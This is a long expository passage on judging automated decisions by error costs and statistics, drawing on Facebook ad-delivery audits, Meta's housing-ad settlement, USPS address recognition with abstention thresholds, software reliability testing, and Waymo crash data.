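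An irrelevant advertisement wastes a moment of someone's attention, valued in the table at a tenth of a cent. The $10 for each job advertisement withheld from a woman is based on the assumption that one in a thousand of these women would have got a job worth $10,000 more to her than her present one. The withheld advertisements are fifty times rarer than the irrelevant ones but cost two hundred times as much in total. Even if the $10 is ten times too high, they cost twenty times as much. An engineer who watched only the overall error rate would hardly notice them, because eliminating them all would lower it only from 1.02% to 1%.

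The total can also hide losses to one group. The employer presumably still fills the vacancies. If the server showed the 20,000 job advertisements to men instead, and men got the jobs at the same rate, their gains would cancel out the women's losses and the net cost would be zero, even though 20 women would have missed out on jobs because they were women. Their losses appear only if the cost is calculated separately for each group.

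The two errors also differ in whether anyone notices them. A user can scroll past an irrelevant advertisement, but won't know that a relevant job advertisement was never shown. By the time anyone discovers a pattern of missing advertisements, the employer has probably hired someone.

### Skewed delivery on Facebook

Ali and colleagues found that Facebook could deliver advertisements unevenly even when the advertiser had tried to reach everyone. They spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of advertisements, using only the tools available to any customer. In their main comparisons, they ran different advertisements at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. Because the advertisements faced the same competition, a large difference in who saw them had to come from their content and how Facebook's system handled it.

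Facebook reported the gender of the people reached, but not their race. The researchers used North Carolina's public voter records, which include race, to build audiences with white voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another. They could then infer the race of the people who saw an advertisement from Facebook's report of where it had appeared. They could not classify the about 10% of deliveries that fell outside the chosen regions.

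They advertised eleven kinds of job, using five different pictures for each. In the most extreme cases, the audience for lumber job ads was 90% male and 72% white, the audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% female, and the audience for taxi driver ads was 75% Black. For housing, the Black share of the audience ranged from 51% to more than 72%, depending on the property advertised.

Price was one cause of the skew in who saw the advertisements. When the researchers ran an identical advertisement with daily budgets from $1 to $50, men made up over 55% of the audience at very low budgets and under 45% at high ones. This fits the hypothesis that other advertisers bid more to reach women, so an advertiser with a small budget loses those auctions. The audience can therefore be uneven even when every auction follows the same neutral rule.

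Predicted relevance was another cause. The researchers took pictures likely to interest mainly men or mainly women and made them 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but software could still read the image. All the advertisements targeted American adults on Facebook. Men made up about 60% of the audience for those with hidden "male" pictures and about 45% for those with hidden "female" pictures. Users couldn't have reacted to the hidden pictures, so Facebook was almost certainly classifying the images automatically and using the result to choose the audience.

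Ali and colleagues don't claim that skew is always wrong. Their advertisement for a list of country albums reached an 80% white audience, which may be what relevance prediction is supposed to do. Their figures show how their own advertisements for lumber jobs were delivered, not how such advertisements are usually delivered. They measured who saw the advertisements, but not whether anyone then applied for a job or rented a home. The study is therefore good evidence of how often the system passes over one group, but it doesn't show how much harm each error does.

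### Why explaining each advertisement would miss the pattern

Suppose Facebook had explained each of these choices. It might tell a man that he is seeing a lumber job because people like him often click on such advertisements, and tell a woman that she is seeing cosmetics for the same reason. Both explanations could be true, but the woman still wouldn't learn about the job she didn't see. A rejected borrower knows about the refusal and can ask why, while this woman doesn't know there is anything to ask about. Ali and colleagues point out that users can remove some of the interests Facebook has inferred for them, but have no control over what it infers they are *not* interested in. They also cite research by Andreou and colleagues, who found that Facebook's explanations of its advertisements were incomplete and sometimes misleading, though even complete explanations would cover only the advertisements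 people saw.

The evidence of unfairness comes from comparing many people. If an advertisement reaches *n* people and the expected share of men is *p*, chance typically moves the observed share by about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With an expected share of 50% and an audience of 20, that is 11 percentage points, so nobody could detect a real skew of five points. With an audience of 10,000, it is half a point, and a five-point skew is unmistakable. A statistical audit can therefore show that a system treats groups differently even when nobody could prove that any single choice was wrong.

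Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested in 2017 that people looking for bias may need to understand the general patterns in a system, while people who want a decision justified need the reasons for that decision. An audit of outcomes can find the pattern without anyone understanding the model, but it doesn't identify the cause. Ali and colleagues had to vary the budgets and hide the pictures to do that. The cause matters for correcting the skew, because a larger budget might bring in more women without changing how the software classifies images. For an audit, somebody also has to decide which groups to compare and find out who belongs to them.

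### The settlement with Meta

The main legal response was *United States v. Meta Platforms*, summarised on the Justice Department's case page. In June 2022 the US government alleged that Meta's system for delivering housing advertisements discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics protected under the Fair Housing Act. A court approved a settlement six days after the government filed its complaint. Meta paid the maximum civil penalty of $115,054, stopped using one of its audience tools for housing advertisements, and agreed to build what it called the Variance Reduction System.

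The system starts from the share of views that each group would be expected to get. It bases this on all the advertisements that people in the target audience saw on Meta's platforms over the previous 30 days. It then compares the expected shares with the actual ones:

variance = ½ × Σ |expected share − actual share|

If men and women should each get 50% of the views but men get 40% and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. A tenth of the views would have to move from women to men to close the gap. The software shifts views by raising or lowering the advertiser's bid for particular users. Meta takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postal codes. The remedy, like the evidence, is statistical and doesn't require Meta to explain any individual choice.

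The settlement also specifies how much error is allowed. Among housing advertisements with at least 300 views, it required 80.1% to have a racial variance of no more than 10%, and 90.2% to meet the same limit for sex. Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta proposed and the Justice Department accepted as reviewer, reported in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) that the actual figures for January to April 2024 were 81.4% and 94.2%. Meta therefore complied even though nearly one in five of these advertisements exceeded the limit for race. Guidehouse calculated the figures from summary data supplied by Meta and, as Imana and colleagues note, did not run its own test advertisements.

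Imana and colleagues bought 36 pairs of identical advertisements and switched on the system for one of each pair by labelling it as housing. They used no real housing advertisements, because leaving the label off one would break Meta's rules. In all 18 pairs that tested race, variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. But the researchers had to estimate the expected shares from the advertisements that ran with the system on, which probably makes the system look more precise than it is.

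The results for reach and price do not depend on that estimate. With the system on, the advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12%. In four of six comparisons using a hair product advertisement, both groups saw less of it. Reducing everyone's access to the level of the worst-off group lowers the variance without helping anyone find a home.

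The settlement's measure has other gaps. It counts views, not people, so showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would qualify as perfectly equal. It also gives every advertisement above the minimum size the same weight. Imana and colleagues calculated from a sample of political advertisements that if Meta left out the largest 19%, as the racial target for advertisements with over 1,000 views would allow, 78.9% of all views would go uncorrected, though they didn't show that Meta does this. Ebadolahi (2025) adds in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that the system covers only race and gender, not disability or national origin, and doesn't consider combinations such as being both Black and a woman.

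When the system launched, Inman (2023) reported that Meta would extend it to advertisements for jobs and credit. The legal targets do not apply to those advertisements, and the system seems weaker for them. Imana and colleagues ran the same hair product advertisement under different labels. Its audience was 60–65% Black with no label, 55–60% when they labelled it as jobs or credit, and 43–44% when they labelled it as housing. The test was small, with one advertisement and three audiences, but it suggests that the kind of skew Ali and colleagues found in job advertisements had not gone away.

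The Justice Department announced that court oversight and regular reviews would continue through 27 June 2026. Unless the parties have extended that arrangement, outsiders now have to rely on what Meta publishes or buy their own test advertisements.

### Fraudulent advertisements

An ad server can also do harm by showing people the wrong advertisements. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces articles from late 2025 based on internal Meta documents. According to one document, Meta's platforms showed users an estimated 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, which had clear signs of fraud. In 2022 Meta had classed such advertisements as a "low severity" problem that made for a bad user experience.

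At that volume, even a very small chance of harm adds up. If one showing in ten million led someone to lose $500 (again, an invented figure), the victims would lose $750,000 a day. The losses would probably be uneven, since someone who has just fallen for one scam is more likely to be shown another. According to the documents, people who click on scam advertisements tend to see more of them because the system treats the click as a sign of interest.

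Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. If Meta could only ban an advertiser or leave it alone, that threshold would minimise expected harm only if banning an honest advertiser did 19 times as much harm as leaving a fraudulent one in place. That is hard to believe once the victims' losses are included. But Meta could also charge suspected fraudsters more in the auction. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that tests of this policy showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

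Stone also said that the documents gave a selective view, and that an internal projection that scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of Meta's 2024 revenue was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements. Stone declined to give a corrected figure, but said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

The dispute has reached the courts. In October 2026, the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office announced a lawsuit against Meta (*Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*). The office alleges that Meta knowingly used account data to help advertisers reach the people most likely to respond to scams, and that older people have lost substantial sums. MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) reports that Meta argued in another case that its terms of service do not promise the "impossible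 task" of keeping misleading content from every user. According to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*, a federal judge in California found Meta's arguments "very compelling" in a suit by two financial professionals whom scammers had impersonated. Meta may well win such cases, but its legal liability is separate from how much the victims lost.

### What platforms and advertisers reply

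The platforms' best argument is that selecting an audience makes advertising useful. People see fewer things they don't want, advertisers waste less money, and the revenue keeps services free. This argument is convincing for most products. A cosmetics company has little to gain from reaching as many men as women, and the men who miss its advertisements lose almost nothing.

Facebook's other early defence was weaker. Ali and colleagues quote its argument in court that advertisers are "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". But in their experiments, Facebook's system delivered ads to very different people although the advertiser chose the same audience and budget each time.

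Advertisers have a better claim to be treated as bystanders. An employer can ask for a broad audience, get a narrow one, and face legal trouble over a skew it neither chose nor knew about. With Meta's Variance Reduction System, the advertiser also pays for the correction through higher prices, and Meta doesn't disclose how much the system adds. Imana and colleagues tested an alternative that splits an advertiser's budget, and found that it reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's method.

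Ali and colleagues suggest that platforms could switch off optimisation for some advertisements, or move those for housing, jobs and credit to a separate listing that users search. If an ad server selected only among advertisements for things like shoes, holidays and cosmetics, its decisions would come much closer to having "no significant consequences", provided that the platform also kept out fraudulent ones.

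## Automating clear cases and passing on doubtful ones: postal sorting

A machine that sorts letters can pass doubtful ones to a person, which researchers call *abstention*. An ad server can't do this because it has to fill every free slot. Abstention makes a difficult task much easier to automate, because the machine has to be accurate only on the letters it keeps. How many it should keep depends on how serious errors are, how much human sorters cost, and how accurately they read.

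### How a machine reads an address

The US Postal Service (USPS) handles a letter in roughly these steps, most of which appear in USPS's *Distribution Technology in the Postal Service* (2003):

1. A camera photographs the envelope as it passes.
2. Software looks at everything written on the front and picks out the block of text that is the destination address. If it picks the return address, the letter goes back to the sender.
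3. Recognition software works out the characters and words in that block.
4. The software looks up the result in a national directory, which has a code for every address.
5. The machine prints the code on the envelope as a barcode, and from then on cheaper machines only have to read the barcode.

The full code has 11 digits: five for the delivery zone, four for the route and a segment of it, and two from the street number. The barcode USPS used in 2003 represented each digit with five bars, exactly two of them tall. A scanner that misread one bar would find one or three tall bars for that digit, so the mistake would show up at once.

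When the first reader fails, the machine prints an identification tag on the back of the envelope and sends the picture to a second computer. USPS's *Additional Remote Computer Read (RCR) Decision Analysis Requests*, a set of investment reports from the early 1990s, explains that this computer can take longer and use methods better suited to handwriting. The first reader has only about 180 milliseconds per letter. A person sees the picture only after every computer has failed, as USPS explained in 2004. This person, called a keyer, types in the missing information at a remote encoding center that may be hundreds of miles away. The result goes back to the sorting plant, where a machine uses the tag to match it to the letter.

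A computer can also pass on just part of a decision. In tests in 1992 and 1993, the better versions of the second reader worked out the complete code for about 14% of the images they received and part of it for about 46%. A keyer who already has the five-digit ZIP Code doesn't need to type it. Together, the complete and partial codes reduced the keyers' work by at least 25%.

### Why the directory is good evidence

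Most addresses identify the town twice, by name and by ZIP Code. If the software misreads 84101 as 34101, the directory lists that code under Naples, Florida, which does not match the "Salt Lake City" written on the envelope.

Suppose, for illustration, that the software misreads 5% of ZIP Codes, and that the rest of the address happens to fit the wrong code in 1% of those misreadings. Then only 0.05% of letters get a wrong code that passes the check against the directory. The directory records which places exist and was compiled without the address reader, so it is a different kind of evidence from the software's own estimate that it has read the address correctly.

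The directory check is weaker for parts of the address that repeat less information. If 12 Elm Street and 17 Elm Street both exist, checking the directory won't show that the software read a 2 as a 7. A random 11-digit code would match a real address less than once in 500 tries, since there are 100 billion possible codes and, according to USPS, the United States had 170.4 million delivery points in fiscal 2025, but misreadings aren't random. USPS's error limits for the second reader fit this pattern, at 2% for the first five digits and 4% for the rest.

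The directory check doesn't catch every error. If the software reads the return address by mistake, the address still passes because it is real. An address the recipient left last year also passes if the software reads it correctly.

### Reading handwriting, from 1989 to now

Handwriting was the hard part of automating mail sorting. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a neural network on handwritten ZIP Code digits from real mail. To get the error rate down to 1% among the digits it accepted, they had to let it reject about 9%. If the five digits of a ZIP Code were independent, such a network would accept all five in only 62% of codes (0.91⁵), and nearly 5% of those codes would contain an error (1 − 0.99⁵). The digits aren't actually independent, because someone who writes one badly tends to write the others badly too. Even so, reading single digits this well was far from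 enough to sort handwritten mail without human help.

USPS opened its first remote encoding center in Salt Lake City in 1994, and The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016) recalls that it was expected to run for ten years. There were soon 55 such centers. At their peak, they had 32,000 employees and processed 24 billion images a year. Better software then took over most of the work:

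| Year | Handwritten addresses read by machine | Remote encoding centers |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | under 2% | 55 |
| 2003 | about 80% | 20 |
| 2024 | nearly 98% | 1 |

The last percentage comes from USPS's *Postal Facts*, which also gives 99.5% for machine-printed mail. According to USPS's *The Postal Service’s digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024), the Salt Lake City center, the one still open, has more than 730 employees and receives about 2.3 million images a day, compared with an average of about 66 million a day across all the centers at their peak. Software accounts for only part of that fall, because people also send far fewer handwritten letters.

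The same article reports that machines can read about 99% of addresses. USPS's *Employees who decipher illegible addresses spotlighted* (2015) had already reported that USPS could sort 99% of letters electronically, at a time when the center had more than 1,500 employees. Figures rounded to a whole percentage point can hide a large change, since a rise from 98.6% to 99.4% would cut the keyers' work by more than half.

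Some of the remaining mail is hard to read for reasons other than bad handwriting. NALC, the union of American letter carriers, mentions people who put the parts of the address in the wrong order and senders abroad who don't know the American format. In Route Fifty's *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals* (1999), John Rapp, a USPS vice president, expected more centers to close but thought there might always be some mail that computers couldn't read. More centers have closed since then, and computers still can't read some mail.

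All these percentages measure how much mail the machines read, and a machine can easily read more by guessing. USPS had to deal with this when it hired a contractor to improve the software. The *Letter Recognition Enhancement Program Decision Analysis Report* (2001) set a target of raising the share of letters read from 85.2% to 93.2%, with an error rate below 2%. USPS would pay the contractor for each extra percentage point read, provided the error rate did not rise, and would also pay for each tenth of a point by which the error rate fell. It would check the results on a large national sample of images. Its engineers put a dollar value on both kinds of improvement, in effect deciding how many extra letters read were worth one extra error.

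### Chow's rule

The same comparison can be made for a single letter. C. K. Chow worked out the rule in 1957, for machines that recognise characters. Let *p* be the probability that the machine's best reading is wrong, *h* the cost of having a person handle the letter, and *e* the cost of an error. If the machine keeps the letter, the expected cost is *p* × *e*, the same sum of probability and harm as for advertisements. If it passes the letter on, and the person always reads it correctly, the cost is *h*. Passing it on is cheaper when

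*p* × *e* > *h*, or *p* > *h*/*e*

In its 2001 report, USPS assumed that a keyer would process 605 images per hour of work at $18.73 an hour, or about 3 cents an image. The cost of a misrouted letter is harder to find, and the 50 cents used here is only an illustration. USPS reported in 2003 that it spent over $1 billion a year forwarding, returning or otherwise redirecting more than 5 billion letters and other items, or roughly 20 cents each. The rest of the 50 cents is for the delay. The threshold is then 3/50, or 6%. A letter with a 10% chance of error should go to a keyer, because letting the machine keep it would cost 5 cents on average. The machine should keep a letter with a 2% chance of error, since the average cost is only 1 cent.

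A postal ballot needs a much lower threshold because a misrouted ballot may arrive too late to count. In August, Save the Post Office (2026), a website that follows the US mail, carried a report that more ballots were arriving late and being thrown out. If an error costs $20 (also an invented figure), the threshold is 0.03/20, or 0.15%, forty times stricter. The machine can apply this threshold only if something on the envelope identifies it as a ballot.

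### The curve of errors against abstentions

Lowering the threshold sends more letters to people and leaves fewer errors among those the machine sorts. Chow analysed this trade-off in 1970. The curve of errors against letters passed on falls steeply at first, because the first letters passed on are those the machine is most likely to get wrong, and then flattens out. At a threshold of *t*, passing on one more letter prevents *t* errors on average, so the slope of the curve is −*t*. Chow's rule sets the threshold where passing on one more letter costs as much as the errors it prevents.

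An invented batch of 1,000 letters illustrates this. The machine has a 0.2% chance of misreading each of 900 letters, a 4% chance for each of 60, a 20% chance for each of 30, and a 60% chance for each of the last 10. The costs are the same as above, and the keyers make no mistakes.

| Letters sent to keyers | Expected errors | Total cost at 50 cents an error | Total cost at $20 an error |
|---|---|---|---|
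| None | 16.2 | $8.10 | $324.00 |
| The worst 10 | 10.2 | $5.40 | $204.30 |
| The worst 40 | 4.2 | $3.30 | $85.20 |
| The worst 100 | 1.8 | $3.90 | $39.00 |
| All 1,000 | 0 | $30.00 | $30.00 |

For ordinary letters, the cheapest choice is to send people only the 40 whose chance of error is above the 6% threshold. That removes about three-quarters of the errors and leaves 96% of the work to the machine. If the letters were all ballots, it would be cheapest to have people read every one, because even the easiest have a chance of error above the 0.15% threshold for ballots. Almost full automation could therefore be justified for ordinary letters but not for ballots, even with the same software.

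Research on *selective prediction* applies this idea to modern neural networks. The operator sets a limit on the error rate and finds the threshold that lets the system decide as many cases as possible within that limit. In 2017, Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv showed how to choose the threshold from a test sample with a statistical guarantee. Their image classifier gave five guesses per picture, answering for almost 60% of the pictures and abstaining on the rest. They could guarantee with 99.9% confidence that, when it answered, all five guesses would be wrong at most 2% of the time.

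### When the keyers make mistakes

The table flatters the keyers. At the first remote encoding centers, the keyers' own rate of missorted mail was about 2%, which was better than the 3% target. If a person misreads the letter with probability *q*, passing it on costs *h* + *q* × *e*, and the rule becomes

*p* − *q* > *h*/*e*

For ordinary letters, a *q* of 2% raises the threshold from 6% to 8%, and sending the worst 40 is still the best choice in the table. For ballots, the best choice changes. Sending all 1,000 to keyers would now produce 20 errors and cost $430, while sending the worst 100 would cost $79. The machine reads the other 900 more accurately than a person does, so a rule requiring a person to read every ballot would cause more of them to be misrouted.

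A second keyer would help if the two made mistakes independently. Both would then be wrong on only one letter in 2,500, and USPS could investigate whenever they disagreed. But if the ink has run, it will probably mislead both keyers in the same way.

The threshold also depends on how fast keyers work. A keyer quoted by USPS described processing about 900 images an hour, with around 3.5 seconds for each. If difficult images took twice as long as the 2001 report assumed, keying one would cost 6 cents and the threshold for ordinary letters, ignoring keyers' errors, would double to 12%. Passing letters to keyers is also less worthwhile when so many arrive at once that they miss the day's delivery while waiting.

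The most useful thing to know is which addresses people read better than the machine, and an average error rate for people doesn't show that. The machine might have a 60% chance of misreading a smudged address, and a keyer 55%. That difference of 5 percentage points is less than the 6 needed, so keying the address isn't worth 3 cents even though the machine is probably wrong. If the lines of an address are in the wrong order, the machine might have a 30% chance of error and a keyer only 1%, so that address should go to a person.

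Computer scientists call the general problem *learning to defer*. In 2018, David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed training a system on people's decisions as well as the correct answers, so that it passes on the cases in which the person is likely to do better. In 2020, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag gave a training method that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, approaches the best possible division of work. The approach needs records of how people decide easy cases as well as hard ones, which an operator who sends people only hard cases won't have. The trained system also goes out of date when experienced staff leave.

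### Poor calibration and changed inputs

Chow's rule uses the true probability of error, but the machine supplies only an estimate. The estimates are *calibrated* if they match how often the machine is right, so that, for example, 90% of the readings given a 90% chance of being right are right. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) points out that neural networks can be accurate without being calibrated. If the software gives a 2% chance of error to letters that it misreads 10% of the time, the rule lets the machine sort them at an average cost of 5 cents each, when a keyer would have cost 3.

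An operator can correct for inaccurate confidence estimates if they still rank the letters by how likely the machine is to have read them correctly. People read a sample of letters at each confidence level, and the operator sets the threshold from the errors they find instead of the estimated probabilities. If the machine's worst readings get the highest confidence scores, no threshold will separate good readings from bad ones.

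Both the repair and Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee assume that future cases will resemble the sample. Postal sorting has some protection when they don't, because the directory doesn't depend on the software's training. Unfamiliar handwriting tends to produce readings that match no address, so the letter goes to a person. Letters to a street too new to be in the directory also go to a person. The number of US delivery points rose by nearly 1.9 million, or 1.1%, in fiscal 2025. A lender has no directory of correct answers. If a recession makes borrowers with good records default more often, the lender's model may keep approving them with the same confidence score until the defaults arrive.

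### Who gets passed on

An automated system can also refer some groups' cases to people more often than others'. Senders who learned to write addresses in another country probably have more of their letters keyed by hand, but this usually causes only a short delay that they never notice. Sargeant and colleagues examine lending, where more is at stake. Groups with little data in past lending records tend to get more uncertain predictions, so a uniform threshold sends more of their applications to manual review. Two applicants equally likely to repay may then face different waits, and one applicant's outcome depends on an individual loan officer's judgment.

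Abstention can even make the remaining automated decisions less accurate for such a group. For example, a model might assess 100 applicants from a group it handles poorly. It has high confidence in 50 of its decisions, of which 15 are wrong, and low confidence in the other 50, of which 10 are wrong. Its error rate is 25% if it decides every case, but 30% if it decides only the high-confidence cases. Abstention might still lower the error rate across all applicants, so the operator has to draw the curve for each group separately.

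The threshold itself may be wrong for loans. Sargeant and colleagues measure uncertainty with Shannon entropy. For a decision with two possible outcomes, one of which has probability *p*, this is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when the outcomes are equally likely. With two outcomes, a limit on entropy picks out the same cases as a limit on the chance of error. For example, a 6% chance of error corresponds to an entropy of about 0.33. But an entropy limit treats a 6% chance of lending to someone who will default the same as a 6% chance of refusing someone who would have repaid. These mistakes harm different people to different degrees, so by Chow's reasoning each would have its own threshold.

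Passing a loan application on also assumes that the loan officer can do better than the model. A keyer can often see what the sender wrote, but as Sargeant and colleagues note, the officer, like the model, can only predict whether an applicant will default. The officer may have useful information that the model lacks, such as an explanation for a missed payment, or may only have different prejudices. In the arrangement they study, a person makes every decision, and abstention only hides the model's prediction from that person. They argue that under British law it is better to show the prediction with a warning that it is uncertain, but they don't claim to know whether the warning leads to better decisions.

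## Testing enough to trust a system without explanation

The postal calculations took the machine's error rate as given, but someone has to measure it. Doshi-Velez and Kim's second ground for doing without explanation, validation in real applications, depends on the same kind of measurement. The amount of testing needed depends mainly on how rare the failures have to be. A few hours of checking can show that a sorting machine misreads fewer than one letter in a thousand, but no practical amount of testing could show that an aircraft's control software fails less than once in a billion hours.

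### Proof, statistics and explanation

Doshi-Velez and colleagues, the Berkman Klein working group, compare three ways of holding an automated system to account: theoretical guarantees, statistical evidence and explanation.

A theoretical guarantee is a proof that the system does what its designers specified. The working group's examples include encryption and vote-counting software that provably follows agreed rules. People also accept a lottery because the draw follows a fair procedure, although nobody can explain why a particular number came up. The working group regards proof as the gold standard, but it requires stating both the problem and the solution formally, which people usually can't do.

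Statistical evidence shows how a system performs overall, such as whether an automatic landing system has fewer safety incidents than human pilots. It suits problems where people agree on what counts as a bad outcome and it is acceptable to wait for some to happen. It can't show who was to blame for a particular decision. A hospital might show that its diagnostic software reduces deaths and still be unable to tell a family why the software missed one patient's tumour.

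Explanation is most useful when the goal is unclear or the inputs may be wrong, but requiring it can rule out a more accurate system. If the version without explanations makes fewer errors, the working group thinks society might accept it and only monitor its results. The monitoring would have to confirm that the errors don't fall mainly on protected groups, and that they even out for each individual, so that no one is misjudged every time.

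### The rule of three

Suppose a sorting machine has read *n* letters without a mistake. Its true error rate may still be above zero, because a machine that rarely errs could easily have got through *n* letters by luck. If the chance of misreading a letter is *p*, and the letters are independent of each other, the chance of no mistakes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

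(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A machine with an error rate above 3/*n* would make at least one mistake in more than 95% of tests of *n* cases. The rule also gives the amount of error-free testing needed to rule out a given failure rate. The times for letters in this table assume a keyer checks 605 letters an hour, the speed USPS used in 2001.

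| Failure rate to rule out | Testing needed without a failure | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 letters | 3,000 letters | 5 hours for one keyer |
| 1 in a million letters | 3 million letters | Nearly 2½ years of full-time work for one keyer |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | About 342,000 years for one copy of the system |

A system can still pass the test after a mistake, but the tester needs to check more cases. The upper bound on the error rate rises to about 4.7/*n* after one failure and 6.3/*n* after two, so a tester who finds one misread letter needs to check about 4,700 letters in total to show an error rate below one in 1,000.

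The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Testing a system on 3,000 envelopes from one company's mailshot, all printed in the same typeface, is closer to running one trial than 3,000.

### Why nobody can test for one failure in a billion hours

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, say the most frequently quoted requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They don't consider this excessive, because in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just met the requirement would still have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once, and every aircraft has many such systems.

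In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long testing would take for a slightly stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. The first failure would take 1.14 million years on average if one copy were tested and 114 years if 10,000 were, but budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

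Speeding up tests helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing to the same target would take about 16 months if a system receives one input a day and a computer can check each response in a tenth of a second. But flight control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so there is little idle time to skip.

Testing still takes too long if engineers fix each fault as it appears and project the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. Between the first and sixth fixes, one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testers first find the bugs that cause the most failures, and those that remain can be very rare. Littlewood and Strigini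 cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a fault worse than the old one, so testers have to build up a new test record after each fix before trusting the system.

Another idea is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion (3p², where p is one in a million). In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs, and joint failures were much more common than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle correctly, so the versions tend to fail on the same ones. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would take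 as much testing as showing that a single program fails rarely enough.

What about engineers' reasons for confidence before the test starts? Littlewood and Strigini show that a tester with no such reasons, who has seen a system run for *t*₀ hours without failing, should estimate its chance of running for another *t* hours as

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure, but only a 9% chance of running another 10,000. Confidence in a far longer run requires other evidence, such as the developer's past success. But even if a method has produced ten sufficiently reliable products out of ten, similar reasoning gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of being reliable enough. A 1 in 12 chance of falling short is much too high when the requirement is no more than one failure in a billion hours.

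In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini reviewed their earlier argument and found that it still held. Faster computers had made it possible to simulate far more testing, but this shifted the doubt to the simulator and the software that checks each answer. They also rejected the fixed limits that others had attributed to them, because what testing can show depends on the system and the money available. When testing could not show that a system met its requirement, they advised withholding the system, or openly setting a less strict requirement and defending it as an acceptable risk.

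Testing alone, then, can't give people enough reason before launch to trust a system to avoid the rarest failures. The combined record of many copies in use can provide that reason later, but only if people agree to use the system before that record exists.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the clearest example of this problem. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the rule of three gives 3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million, or 275 million miles without a death. The distance grows if the aim is to measure the rate or to prove an improvement:

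| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by driving them before launch, and recommended pilot schemes and rules that change as evidence comes in.

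They also warned that the benchmark set by human drivers changes over time. The American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles driven in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, but was back up to 1.20 in 2024.

Google's project became the taxi company Waymo, which reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 82% fewer crashes involving any injury than Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, and 95% fewer involving serious injury or death. That 95% means about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a gap that chance could hardly explain. But Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, so its figures can't be used to answer RAND's question about deaths.

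The rule of three is also a useful check on the results for individual cities. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in three of them because it has had none there:

| City | Miles driven | Upper bound per million miles (3/*n*) | Human benchmark per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

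Having no serious crashes is strong evidence in Los Angeles that the cars are safer than people, but the evidence is borderline in Austin. In Atlanta the true rate could still be worse than the human one, because a typical driver would be expected to have about 1.9 serious crashes over that distance and would have a 15% chance of having none by luck. Atlanta's record is already long enough to draw conclusions about more common crashes. In an earlier update, after 5.4 million miles there, Waymo reported statistically significant reductions of 94% in crashes that set off an airbag and 86% in those that injured someone.

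### How fair is the comparison with human drivers?

Waymo has to report any contact that causes damage, while people often don't tell the police about a crash. Waymo therefore raises its benchmark, the human rate of injury crashes, to allow for the 32% that go unreported, a national estimate that may be wrong for a particular city. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.6, and Waymo's advantage from 82% to 74%. The figure for serious injuries includes no correction, which probably makes Waymo look slightly worse than it should. Waymo also adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

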